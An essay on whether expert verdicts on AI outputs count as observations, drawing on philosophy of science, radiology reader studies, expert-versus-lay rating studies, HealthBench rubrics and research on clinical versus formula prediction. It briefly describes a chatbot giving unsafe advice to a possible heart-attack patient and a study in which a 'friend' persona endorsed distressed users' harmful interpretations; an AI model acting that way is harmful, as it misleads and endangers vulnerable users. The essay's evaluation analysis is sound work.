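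A reply, *Shapere on Observation*, objects that Shapere's examples involve probabilities while his definition is absolute. It finds that only one difference between neutrinos and light could plausibly support the definition, which is how much the information changes in transit, and argues that the definition fails even on that basis. This is a problem for anyone who wants a sharp line between observing and inferring, but Shapere's three questions about source, journey and receptor are still useful without one.

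In radiology, the first two questions have good answers. Physicists know how tissue absorbs X-rays and how the rays mark a film. But the receptor is a person, and researchers in the 1940s found out how much people vary. American doctors wanted to know which type of chest film was best for detecting tuberculosis in mass screening. Lysen describes how a team compared hundreds of evaluations by five readers and found that no film type was clearly best. The readers mattered far more than the film type. They disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases, and with their own earlier verdicts on the same films in about 20%. Later studies found similar figures in other countries, and highly experienced radiologists who reread a set of films varied just as much.

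The 20% is a particular problem for the first view. An observation sentence must be tied to a definite range of stimulations. If one reader calls the same film diseased in March and clear in May, "This film shows tuberculosis" is not firmly tied to any such range, even for that reader. Quine admits that observation sentences are vague at the edges, and a screening programme with small films and mostly healthy people produces many borderline cases. Presumably the same radiologists would have agreed about a broken thigh bone every time. Several reports from the 1950s indicated that a second reading, by the same or another radiologist, reduced the number of abnormalities missed. This suggests that many of the disagreements came from readers missing something that was there, rather than from differences of taste.

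By then, scientists were relying on trained eyes as a matter of principle, according to the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who studied the atlases that teach scientists in each field what to look for. Galison (2015) summarises their history in three stages, each of which added to the earlier ones without replacing them. Eighteenth-century atlas makers drew the perfect skeleton or leaf, relying on a sage who could see past the defects of any particular specimen. From the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists pursued what Daston and Galison call *mechanical objectivity*, the ideal of keeping their own interpretation out of their images. When the physiologist Otto Funke drew haemoglobin crystals in the 1850s, he included the yellowed edges and distorted corners that he knew his microscope had caused, because that was what he saw. *Trained judgement* emerged in the twentieth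 century as the ideal of an expert who has learned to recognise patterns and discount the instrument's faults. Galison stresses that this ability comes from long and careful training rather than genius.

A rubric that tells graders to tick only what is on the page resembles Funke's rule, while a request for an expert's overall impression relies on trained judgement. The history shows that relying on such judgement is an ordinary scientific practice, but the X-ray researchers had to measure how well a particular group of experts judged.

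### What a clinician observes when grading an answer

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since the morning and his jaw aches. The chatbot suggests antacids and an appointment later in the week. A doctor grading the answer immediately says it is unsafe, because the man may be having a heart attack.

Quine's definition fits this case quite well. The stimulus is the text of the message and the answer, which are the same for every grader. The community is the doctors who treat such patients. The report is "This answer is unsafe", and we would expect almost all of them to agree with it immediately. The doctor is reading rather than looking at a lung, but nothing in Quine's, Sellars's or Brandom's account rules out counting a trained response to words as an observation.

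Other verdicts on the same answer fit this view less well. "It does not tell him to call an ambulance" is an observation, but anyone who can read can make it. "Four out of ten" requires the doctor to weigh the dangerous advice against a clear layout and a kind tone, and two doctors who see the same features may weigh them differently. "He would have done better with the other chatbot" is a prediction, and here Shapere's question about the journey matters. The words of the answer reach the grader unaltered, but what happens to the patient depends on what he left out of his message, what he does next and how the disease develops, and the grader has none of that information.

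GDPval's hour-long comparisons do not produce observations by Quine's standard either. A lawyer comparing two memos opens the reference files, checks one passage against another and changes her mind. Her verdict is the conclusion of an investigation, though many of the steps may have been observations, such as noticing that a clause would be unenforceable. A defender of the first view can accept this and claim only that those steps are trained observations. In that case, an evaluation that publishes only the final preference leaves out the steps, which are what the view supports best.

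One of Sellars's stories, as Brandom retells it, suggests another difficulty. John works in a tie shop and reliably tells green ties from blue ones in daylight. Then the shop installs electric lighting, which makes some blue ties look green to him. When he realises this, he learns to say "It looks green" instead of "It is green". His trained response is the same as before, but he no longer vouches for it.

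Professionals who grade AI outputs may be in a similar position. They learned their skills on work by colleagues and students, where a confident, well-organised document usually shows that the writer understands the subject. A language model can produce such a document whether or not the content is right. A grader's sense that a care plan is sound could then be wrong in the way John's sense of colour is, and every grader with the same training could make the same mistake. Until someone has tested how reliable such impressions are on AI work, the careful verdict would be "It looks sound to me", which evaluation forms do not usually offer as an option.

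### Do trained graders see what others miss?

If expert verdicts are trained observations, experts should notice things that laypeople don't, and should agree about them more often. Two recent studies compare experts with laypeople on the same outputs.

Chi and colleagues studied GPT-5.6's responses to Reddit posts by distressed people. They worked with a clinical psychologist to write criteria for three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. Endorsement can sound supportive while reinforcing a harmful interpretation. Two people from a university's professional counselling programme applied the criteria, and 94 American adults recruited online applied an adapted version, supplying about three ratings per response.

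The experts agreed with each other much more than the laypeople did. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. Among the laypeople, the intraclass correlation was below 0.30 for the first two and 0.08 for endorsement. A majority of the lay raters noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. Both groups had written criteria but, as the first view would predict, the criteria alone did not enable the laypeople to match the experts.

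But the lay raters' trouble with endorsement may have more to do with caution than with poor perception.

| Behaviour | Lay majority reports it when both experts saw it | Lay majority reports none when both experts saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsement | 60% | 86% |

The two percentages add up to 145 for soothing, 147 for reframing and 146 for endorsement, where random guessing would give 100 and perfect agreement with the experts would give 200. By this measure, the lay raters were about equally good at telling whether each behaviour was present. But they were more reluctant to say that a response endorsed the user's view, a pattern Chi and colleagues call conservative. Clearer instructions about when to report endorsement might recover some of the missing 12 cases without clinical training.

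The lay average also agreed with the expert average on endorsement at 0.41, about as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging both groups' ratings makes the lay raters' agreement with the experts look stronger in this comparison. Still, the lay raters' individual ratings were almost unrelated, so their average could hardly have matched the experts' this well unless the little they had in common was also what the experts were responding to. On soothing, the experts agreed with each other (0.80) much more than the lay average agreed with them (0.53). The evidence that expert ratings reflect training is therefore strongest for soothing, the behaviour that poses the least risk.

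GPT-5.6 answered each post with no special role, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend endorsed the user's interpretation of events more often than the therapist did, by 13 percentage points. But when the researchers asked lay raters how helpful the responses were, they rated all three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average scores were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no sign that the friend behaved differently.

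The second study is about literary writing, where people are more inclined to doubt that there is anything to observe. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 trained readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in writing and 516 general readers with a college education. In the first round, the models worked only from instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

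| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI for quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Chose AI for quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Chose AI for style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Chose AI for style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |
| Kappa for quality, prompted / fine-tuned | 0.41 / 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.12 |
| Kappa for style, prompted / fine-tuned | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.26 |

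(The percentages for the prompted models are conversions from the study's odds ratios.)

The trained readers were responding to something that most general readers did not notice or did not mind. When two general readers judged the prompted models on style, they chose the same passage only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. The trained readers also changed their verdicts when the text changed, as good observers should. If they had simply disliked machines and could always recognise them, they would have kept choosing the human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which reports majority votes from an experiment of the same design, found that the gap between experts and laypeople on quality fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after fine-tuning. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language by which the experts had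 recognised AI writing.

It is less clear what the trained readers were observing. They may have seen clichés and correctly judged the writing to be worse, or they may have sensed that a machine wrote the passage and marked it down for that. Fine-tuning would reverse their verdicts in either case, because it removed both the clichés and the signs of AI authorship. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose an AI passage when its detection score was higher, and the stylistic features that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured, mainly the density of clichés, explained only 16.4% of this effect. The rest would fit Polanyi's view that good readers respond to more than anyone has listed, but a sceptic would call it prejudice. An experiment with clichéd passages by human writers,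 or with false labels, could help to separate the two explanations.

In Brandom's terms, the study gives good evidence for the first part of an observation, the reliable response, but leaves the second part open. If the readers were responding to signs of AI and reporting "worse writing", they were like John under the electric lights, who had good eyesight but was wrong about the color of the ties.

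The general readers agreed with one another very little, but on quality they favoured the prompted models too consistently for it to be chance. They may have missed what the trained readers saw, or seen it and liked it. Doctors can settle a disagreement over a chest X-ray by examining the lung, but there is no equivalent check for these judgments of quality.

### Astrologers, and who belongs to the community

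Two astrologers who learned from the same handbook look at the same birth chart and both say without hesitation that its owner will have a setback at work in the spring. They agree as soon as they see the chart, as graduates of the imagined school of aura readers would, so their forecast seems to count as an observation sentence.

Quine could reply that observation sentences are only the beginning of a test. In his example, a team of mineralogists finds an unfamiliar pinkish crystal and calls it litholite. One of them has a theory of its composition, which implies that litholite gives off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. This is an *observation categorical*, a generalisation of the form "whenever this, that" in which both halves are observable. The team heats a sample and sniffs, and if there is no smell, that counts against the theory.

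We can treat expert verdicts in the same way. "Whenever radiologists report this kind of shadow, the surgeon finds a tumour" connects their report to something that other people can check. We can also check whether a setback follows whenever astrologers report a certain kind of chart, but astrologers have no record of passing such tests. The two astrologers observe only the chart. An astronomer would agree with them about the positions of the planets, but their claim about the setback goes beyond what they observe.

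This reply defends radiology but weakens the first view. The reports must now reliably match the facts, as Sellars required, and outsiders can check this only if they have some other access to the facts. A demand that graders prove themselves on items with known answers starts from this need. A defender of the first view can still argue that experts need not explain how they reach their verdicts, any more than the chicken sexer does, but not that outsiders should rely on those verdicts before anyone has checked the results.

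The two studies of experts and laypeople do not supply such results either. Chi and colleagues did not follow users to see whether endorsement made them feel or act worse, and they measured what lay raters missed by treating the two experts' joint verdict as the truth. If the experts were seeing endorsement that was not there, the lay raters' 60% would be too low. For literary quality, it is hard to say what would count as a result other than the verdicts of more readers.

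The other objection is about who counts as a member of the community, since Quine defines an observation sentence by the agreement of a community's members. If we count radiologists as incompetent because they dissent, then competent radiologists will always agree, and their agreement isn't evidence of anything.

The remedy is to choose the members by some standard other than their verdicts on the cases at hand. Chi and colleagues recruited from a counselling programme, and Chakrabarty and colleagues required a degree in creative writing. Researchers can then test whether the members agree, and sometimes they don't. The X-ray readers of the 1940s were qualified by any ordinary standard, and the medical profession was shocked by how often they disagreed. It could be shocked only because it had not defined competence by agreement. The two counselling experts also agreed only weakly about endorsement.

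But relying on qualifications can still be circular if teachers, like those in the school of aura readers, pass the students whose verdicts match their own. As Lysen notes, the microbiologist Ludwik Fleck argued in 1935 that what scientists see through a microscope depends on the "thought collective" they belong to. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose people with MFAs as judges, reasoning that a good writer is likely to be a good reader, and the same people had written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but they judged the work of others from similar programmes, who had probably heard much the same advice about clichés.

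Training of this kind doesn't make the verdicts wrong, since everyone learns the word "red" from people who already use it. An outsider can usefully ask what corrected the trainees when they made mistakes. A young radiologist who misses a tumour may hear about it from a surgeon or a pathologist, neither of whom relied on the film alone. A student astrologer hears only from other astrologers. Creative-writing students hear mostly from other writers, although editors and the public eventually judge their work too. Counsellors are somewhere in between, because their clients get better or worse, but this seldom shows whether it helped to agree with a client about who was at fault.

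## Second view: only criteria that others can check can be shared

The two pharmacists with the outdated handbook failed every answer that gave the correct dose, and a reader who saw only their grades could not have found the mistake. If they had written down their standard, "States that the highest safe daily dose is 4 grams," anyone who had read about the later trials could have told them the number was wrong, and they could have corrected all ten grades in a minute.

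The second view holds that experts should write the standard and that other people, or machines, should be able to apply it. An expert may be right about something that no written standard captures, but others can't use that part of the verdict as evidence, because they couldn't tell if it were wrong.

A grader does not always need medical training to apply such a standard. For the man with the tight chest and aching jaw, it takes a doctor's skill to write the criterion "Tells him to call an ambulance now", but a layperson can check whether a response meets it.

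### Operational definitions and exposed professions

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its strictest form, arguing that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. To define length, we describe how to lay a ruler along an object. Psychologists soon adopted such *operational definitions*. A researcher could define an animal's hunger, for example, as the number of hours since it last ate. An operational definition of a safe medical answer would be a list of checks that the answer must pass.

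Bridgman accepted that if a concept is the operations used to measure it, then different operations define different concepts. The distance to a star, which nobody can measure with a ruler, is then not strictly the same kind of thing as the length of a table. Likewise, two hospitals with different checklists for a safe answer would not be disagreeing about safety. Few people who write rubrics would accept this. They think a checklist can be a bad measure of safety, so they must also think there is more to safety than the checklist.

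The historian Theodore Porter offers a political explanation for written rules. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he argues that close-knit groups of scientists rely largely on skill, judgement and trust, while strict rules are more common in fields that outsiders distrust or can pressure. For example, leaders of the American accounting profession argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on accountants' judgement. Regulators, who worried about investors' confidence, wanted standard categories and largely got them.

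The US Army Corps of Engineers had a similar experience after a 1936 law allowed it to build flood-control projects only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways that opposed its projects attacked its figures in Congress, which forced it to spell out its methods. Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. They calculated the benefits differently and got contradictory results. Their open fight lasted more than a decade and helped push the government towards uniform methods.

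Unlike some other professions, Victorian actuaries and accountants persuaded the British government to rely on their skill rather than on explicit standards, despite some serious insurance scandals. Jerome Ravetz recounts this in "In Numbers We Trust" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997), his review of Porter's book.

A company that grades its own AI models is about as exposed as the Corps was, so we should expect it to publish rules. But Porter's history doesn't show that rules produce better decisions. He notes that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading, and that accountants still make many judgements hidden behind routine calculations. Rules can also discourage experts from acting on reasons that outsiders would not understand. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes this objection to transparency in general.

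### Formulas compared with clinicians

Evidence that rules can improve judgement comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone applies a fixed procedure such as an equation. In *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that the mechanical method almost always did at least as well as the clinical method.

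*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, while clinicians' predictions were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16%. The judges' experience made no difference to this pattern, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

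Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a typical case. Interviewers for the Pennsylvania parole board rated how well each prisoner would do on release, and the board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. A year later, no rating correlated with any outcome at more than 0.06. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still very modest.

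In another of their cases, which bears more directly on grading, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant and also gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings predicted survival to some extent. The pathologists had picked up useful information from the slides but lost it when they formed an overall rating. This is a good argument for having experts judge the parts and a rule combine their judgements.

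Dawes and colleagues also describe research that split experts' predictions into a part that a simple weighted sum of the inputs would reproduce and a consistent remainder, which might reflect intuition. Only the first part was related to accuracy, which gives reason to doubt that the best part of expertise is the part nobody can write down. In the few settings where researchers showed experts a formula's result and let them adjust it, the experts did worse than the formula alone.

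The findings carry over to AI grading only in part. In the reviewed studies where doctors beat a formula, the doctors had usually examined the patients and so had information the formula lacked. The formulas also predicted outcomes, such as survival, that researchers could look up and use to set or test the weights. Someone who writes a rubric for legal memos usually has no such outcomes and must choose the weights by judgement. The lack of outcomes may matter less than it seems, because Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas with equal weights often do nearly as well as fitted ones. But equal weights work only if meeting each criterion makes an answer better.

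### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this division of labour on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do.

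Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a public collection hosted by the UK government, explains the scoring with the example of a 45-year-old woman who has diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. The first two columns below paraphrase the example's criteria and points. The two responses are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
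|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safe monitoring | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 12 |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive points, here 22. Response A scores 0.64 and response B scores 0.55, so the response that made something up scores higher. Many doctors would object, and they could use the rubric to show exactly what they object to. They would also see that a heavier penalty can't fix the problem, because even the maximum of 10 points would only bring A level with B. If they had only two verdicts of "A is better", they would have nothing so specific to dispute.

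A language model applies the criteria one at a time. For each criterion, it reads the conversation and returns "met" or "not met" with a reason. The benchmark result is the average score over all conversations.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to judge whether responses met the criteria and checked its verdicts against physicians'. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the data, which contain 60,896 physician verdicts, each on one response and one criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 combines the share of the model's "met" verdicts that match the physicians' with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

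That check used only the 34 general criteria that OpenAI calls consensus criteria, not the thousands written for single conversations. The specific ones may well be easier to apply. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) had clinicians split their standards into very small items, and three model graders matched the experts on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. Broader rubrics leave more room for interpretation. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) had three leading models grade responses with a published 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning. Two of the models matched the physicians' scores on no more than 30% of responses, while physicians matched each other on 67%.

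Because OpenAI published the conversations, criteria and code, outsiders can rerun HealthBench with another grader. Inspect Evals did so with a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, on samples of 250 conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's results. On the hardest conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21 instead of 0.02. Sampling may explain some of the difference, but the gap on the hardest conversations is large enough to suggest that the same written criteria can produce quite different scores when a different model does the grading.

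The criteria also reward completeness, which is the largest category, with 39% of the criteria. Physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored only 0.13, though OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes/no criteria per case. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that their answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Either the doctors' answers were poor or the lists contain many things that a good doctor would leave out.

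Zheng and colleagues used the result to set a threshold of 10 criteria, below which an answer gets no credit. They did so because a plain average can reward an answer for scattered minor points even when it omits a crucial safety check. But an answer can meet 10 criteria and still omit that check, and they acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious an error is.

### HealthBench Professional

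In April 2026 OpenAI released a second test, built from tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot at work. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. According to OpenMFM's summary for clinicians, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician wrote the conversation and its rubric, a second reviewed both, and a final adjudication settled whatever was still unclear. About a third of the tasks came from physicians who were deliberately trying to make the models fail. OpenAI kept 525 of the 15,079 candidate tasks.

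The scoring changed too. A response now loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character response loses nearly 6. This makes it harder to score well by mentioning everything. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader.

The new test also has a more demanding human baseline. Physicians from the relevant specialty answered every task with unlimited time and web access but no AI. They scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The article points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. OpenAI's model also did the grading. A sceptic can again download the tasks and try another grader, the kind of remedy the second view recommends. On the other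 hand, OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for its own recent models, which probably lowered their scores relative to other companies' models.

### From interviews to an automated judge

HealthBench's physicians had to put their standards into words themselves. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for experts who can't easily do so. The team spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The interviewers showed the experts AI outputs and asked what they had noticed, what they were comparing each output with and what would have changed their verdict.

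A small internal group turned the transcripts into draft standards and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. Other experts then used the standards to label a set of model responses. When two of them disagreed, a senior expert chose the label. If a standard kept causing disagreement, the team rewrote it. After that, the team built an automated judge and adjusted it until its labels resembled the experts'. The team did not change the standards while adjusting the judge, so that nobody could make the judge look better by changing what the labels meant.

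The first application was AI answers about news. One set of standards sorts every cited source into six types, from primary documents to informal posts, and flags state-controlled outlets. Another is a flowchart for judging whether an answer is politically neutral. It starts with the type of request, because if the user asked for one side of an argument, giving that side is acceptable and refusing is a failure. If an answer is not neutral, the judge also records which way it leans.

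| Standard | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against final expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six types) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean (three categories) | 0.65 | 0.79 |

All these figures come from test items that the team had not used to adjust the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67 and an F1 above 0.70, so only the experts' agreement on political lean fell short. The two columns are not comparable, because F1 does not correct for chance agreement. The 0.69 is uncertain (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.83) because few of the sources were state-controlled.

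Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality without seeing the experts' standards or labels. The expert-guided judge identified bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. They suggest that experts make tacit distinctions that are hard to infer from examples. A simpler explanation is that the experts used a particular definition of a bad source, which included all commercial and informal content, and the agents had not seen it. A media scholar who had not seen the definition might have done badly too. When the team averaged the scores over whole responses, even the expert-guided judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

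All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds these judges and allows for customer-specific tasks. They argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own work and so need independent, expert-based evaluation. That may be true, but it is also an argument for using Forum AI's services, and Forum AI wrote the standards, recruited the experts and tested the judge. Its policy is to publish the standards but, sensibly, to withhold the test sets so that developers can't train their models on them. Outsiders can therefore read the criteria for neutrality but cannot check the labels behind the 0.86. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth and that a different panel might have produced different labels.

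### Criteria that still need an expert

Under one of Forum AI's standards, a model may call an issue nuanced only if the content is complex. Most readers could not check that about a foreign civil war. Medical rubrics have the same problem whenever they require "appropriate" urgency or an "adequate" explanation. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's consensus criteria, and by majority vote 70.3% were normative, meaning they require an evaluation rather than a check of facts or steps. The models disagreed considerably, so the figure is rough. Still, if only a doctor can tell whether the urgency was appropriate, the rubric has split the expert's verdict into separate criteria that other people cannot fully check.

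Defenders of the second view can reply that splitting a grade into separate criteria is an improvement. Two doctors who give an answer 4 and 7 out of 10 may not know what they disagree about. If they have marked 20 criteria and differ only on whether the answer's urgency was appropriate, they can discuss that, and a reader can see how many points depend on it.

Smaller questions can also make graders more consistent. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) report that agreement rose significantly when their team at Google replaced rating scales for health answers with yes/no questions. The full list of questions took people too long, so a model picked out the relevant ones for each answer. Grading then took about half as long as it had with rating scales, for both experts and non-experts.

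The team also tested whether the yes/no questions could be used to detect a worse answer. It took health data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and had a model answer questions about their health twice, once with all the data and once without key measurements. An automated grader using the yes/no questions reliably gave the second answer a lower score. With rating scales, the difference was smaller and inconsistent. This is better evidence than agreement alone, because the researchers deliberately made one answer worse. But a missing measurement is easy to catch with a checklist, and the result might not extend to an answer that mentions every measurement but is wrong about what they mean together.

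Rewriting "appropriate" in plainer words has limits too. In HealthBench, the wording and length of criteria and responses accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. A more thorough solution is to write a separate criterion for each case, such as "Tells him to call an ambulance now". Anyone can apply that criterion, but it can't be reused for the next patient, and whoever writes it has to foresee what a response might get wrong. A response loses no points for a danger that no criterion mentions, even one that would be obvious to a doctor. How often this happens depends on how much expert judgement can be written down as criteria.

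An evaluator could try to catch such dangers by adding a 10-point item: "A specialist would be happy to send this answer." Dawes and colleagues consider a similar move when they ask whether an expert's overall impression can be an input to a formula, and they admit that the line between rating the parts and combining them is not always clear. The new item would have points and a yes/no answer like all the others, but a layperson still couldn't check it, for the same reason they couldn't check the specialist's original verdict.

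## Third view: graders must earn standing through tests with known answers

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men from a family of fine judges of wine. They try a barrel that everyone expects to be excellent. One man calls the wine good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other calls it good apart from a taste of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

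The third view holds that expert graders should gain their authority by being tested on items whose correct answers have been established by other means. A layperson who can't check a specialist's verdict on a legal memo may still be able to count how often the specialist was right on such items. We rely on a thermometer in the same way, because it gives the right readings in melting ice and boiling water, without needing an explanation for each reading.

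Agreement would have been a poor guide to the two tasters' accuracy, because they named different faults and were both right. The key in the barrel confirmed the leather and the iron, but not their shared opinion that the wine was otherwise good. Hume wanted to settle disputes about poems, where there is no such physical evidence, so he compared finding the key to producing general rules of good writing that a bad critic would have to accept. That is closer to the second view than to the third. He also remarked that the tasters' palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, though this would have been harder to prove. A defender of the third view can agree, and add that outsiders have no reason to rely on a skill until someone has demonstrated it.

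### People as measuring instruments

Piccinini proposes a way to test even people who describe their own experience, which nobody else can observe directly. He treats these people as instruments that measure themselves, the scientists as observers, and the reports as readings. The scientists can then validate the readings as they would any others, by comparing them with independent evidence. Goldman, by contrast, would accept the reports without public validation.

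Piccinini's example is a woman called Fran. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave her a beeper that went off at random, and she described what she had been experiencing just before each beep. She reported up to ten mental images at once, some of which lasted for hours, and no division between figure and background. Hurlburt predicted that ambiguous drawings, such as the one that looks like either a vase or two faces, would not flip back and forth for her as they do for most people. He tested this and was right. The result gave other people some reason to believe Fran's reports, even though they could not see her images.

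Some expert verdicts on AI outputs also have consequences that a layperson can check. If a programmer says that a booking system written by a model will fail when two customers choose the same seat at once, two people with laptops can test it. After several such predictions come true, an outsider has more reason to believe the programmer's complaint that the code is badly organised, which no quick test could confirm.

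### Where to expect skill

Tests take time, so it helps to know in advance which graders are likely to pass them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition, although Klein was known for studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders and Kahneman for studying people's errors. The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert can perceive match the facts the expert wants to know. The expert must also have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

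Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not say how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because stock prices already reflect any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

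Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he kept feeling sure of them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions we can specify.

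Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had come to a similar conclusion by comparing occupations. Livestock judges, astronomers and grain inspectors performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists performed badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did some tasks well and others badly. The first two columns below paraphrase some of the task features that Shanteau thought explained the difference, and the third applies them to grading.

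| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Grading AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| The material holds still | The material keeps changing | Each answer holds still, but new models write differently |
| They judge things | They judge human behaviour | A text is a thing, but its effect on a user is behaviour |
| Similar problems recur | Every problem is new | Depends on the task |
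| The problem splits into parts | It has to be judged whole | Often splits, as medical rubrics show |
| They get feedback | They get none | Graders seldom learn whether they were right |

The last row is the most worrying. Doctors find out what happened to many of the patients they treat, but a doctor grading a chatbot's advice to a stranger doesn't learn how the stranger fared, and could grade for years without improving. If a company told its graders how often they match the majority, they would learn to predict the majority's grades, including its mistakes.

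Goldfarb and colleagues are more optimistic, citing both papers to argue that important tasks in medicine, law, finance and intelligence analysis arguably meet the conditions. Some tasks in these fields surely do, but Shanteau put intelligence analysts among the poor performers, and Kahneman and Klein use them as an example of professionals whose long-term judgements get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback. A field can also meet the conditions for diagnosis but not for grading. A doctor's experience with patients may well carry over to grading a chatbot's answers, but only a test can show how much.

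### Hidden items with known answers

The most direct test is to hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones. The evaluator collects outputs whose correct verdict does not depend on the graders' opinions, either by planting an error in a sound answer, such as a tenfold overdose, or by using an old case in which a biopsy has since settled the diagnosis. The evaluator then shuffles these items into the grading queue in the same format as the rest, so that graders cannot take special care over them, and counts how many they get right.

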